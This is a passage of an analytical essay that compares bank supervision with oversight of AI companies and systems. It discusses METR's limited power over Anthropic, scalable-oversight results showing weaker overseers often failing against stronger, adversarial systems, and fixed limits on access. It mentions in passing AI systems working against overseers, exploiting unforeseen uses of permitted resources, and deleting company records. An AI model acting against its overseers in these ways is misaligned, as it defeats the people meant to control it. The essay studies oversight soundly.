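*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors outright. Banks can't opt out of government supervision, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money.

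Gyges is right about authority, which is the most important difference. The SEC's programme for investment banks was voluntary too, and Cox blamed its failure partly on that. The evidence on independence is less conclusive. Free use of a model is a weaker tie than the fees WaMu paid the Office of Thrift Supervision, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public. Gyges also calls the comparison a deliberate attempt to sabotage regulation, which goes beyond the evidence.

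The argument overrates bank supervisors. The OCC had legal authority and a large team at JPMorgan but did not ask why the bank's VaR had halved. Modeling AI evaluators on resident bank examiners would give them more power but might not lead them to ask better questions.

Embedded evaluators can report publicly on their work, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential. The public did not see the examiners' findings on WaMu and Silicon Valley Bank until the banks had failed. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted its evidence, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI refused. This makes them similar to the agency that Barth and colleagues proposed, except that they have no legal right to see information.

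### Using AI to oversee AI

Overseers who can't keep up may turn to AI themselves. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to check the AI systems banks use. Danielsson and Uthemann ask the harder question of what happens when the authorities use AI for their own work.

Some researchers expect AI to help with routine supervision, where data are plentiful, rules change slowly and mistakes do little harm. They are much more doubtful that it can help prevent crises. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. An AI system may therefore have almost no relevant data and still give confident advice. Authorities must also compete with private firms for the same staff, data and computing power, which cost more than they are used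 to paying.

Danielsson and Uthemann also warn that authorities who depend on the same AI system as the firms they oversee may discover its weaknesses only once a crisis has begun. UBS's layers of control had the same problem when they all relied on the AAA rating. The economists recommend using several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of the free model access it received from Anthropic for data analysis, so an evaluator may already depend on the company it is judging for some of its tools.

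Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that AI could be safely limited to giving advice for long. As officials come to trust the system and lose the ability to work without it, they may have no real alternative to accepting its advice. Something similar happened to American examiners as they stopped reading loan files and came to rely on banks' models, though a determined examiner could still have opened a file.

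Scalable oversight tries to solve this problem directly, with methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how well overseers did in four games and estimated how often such a chain would succeed. It expressed the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 percent, counting a draw as half a win.

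| Game | Estimated success across a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a search for planted flaws | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even in the game where oversight worked best, it failed almost half the time, and it succeeded less often with stronger systems. Because the games are simplified, these percentages don't predict how often real oversight would fail. The differences between games are more informative because they suggest that the choice of task can matter as much as the overseer's ability.

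A longer chain helps only up to a point. Suppose a task favors the overseer enough that it wins half the time against a system rated 400 points higher. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises its chance of winning each step to 76 percent, but both steps must succeed, so the chain works 58 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, it works 52 percent of the time.

### Limits that need less understanding

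*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a different approach, in which weaker overseers limit a stronger system without fully understanding it. The method combines the overseers' objections to each proposed action and keeps adjusting its level of caution to hold the violation rate near a target chosen in advance. With a target of 10 percent, the violation rate was 9.7 percent in a set of software tasks and 10.9 percent in a set of text-based games.

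This is encouraging because the stronger system was working against its overseers. But the guarantee assumes that someone learns after each step whether a violation occurred. It still holds reasonably well if that information is slightly late or inaccurate, but in practice overseers may get reliable information only occasionally, or have to depend on another fallible judge. The method also controls how often violations happen but not how bad they are, which was also a weakness of VaR. According to the paper, the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

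For those, a fixed limit is more promising. A leverage ratio works without a model of each asset, and a company could similarly deny an AI system access to certain equipment, money or networks without predicting how the system would use them. Someone still has to decide what to put off limits, which becomes harder as systems find unforeseen uses for what is permitted. A leverage ratio has a milder version of this problem, because it doesn't stop a bank from choosing riskier assets.

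Buffers transfer less well to AI. Bank supervisors can at least estimate how much capital would cover losses in a severe recession, but nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI system whose abilities evaluators can't measure. Backups and spare capacity would still help after an ordinary failure, such as an AI system deleting a company's records.

Refusing opaque products is the easiest approach for an overseer, who only has to decide whether the other side has made its case. TD's chief executive took this approach to structured products in 2005, and METR did something similar when it found Anthropic's argument about risk inadequate. Refusing means giving up more as AI improves, because the work that nobody can check may include some of the most valuable. TD expected to lose money by leaving a profitable business, but it could decide for itself that safety was worth the price. An AI company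 that refuses to use work it can't check may fall behind a competitor that accepts it, and METR had no power to make Anthropic stop.
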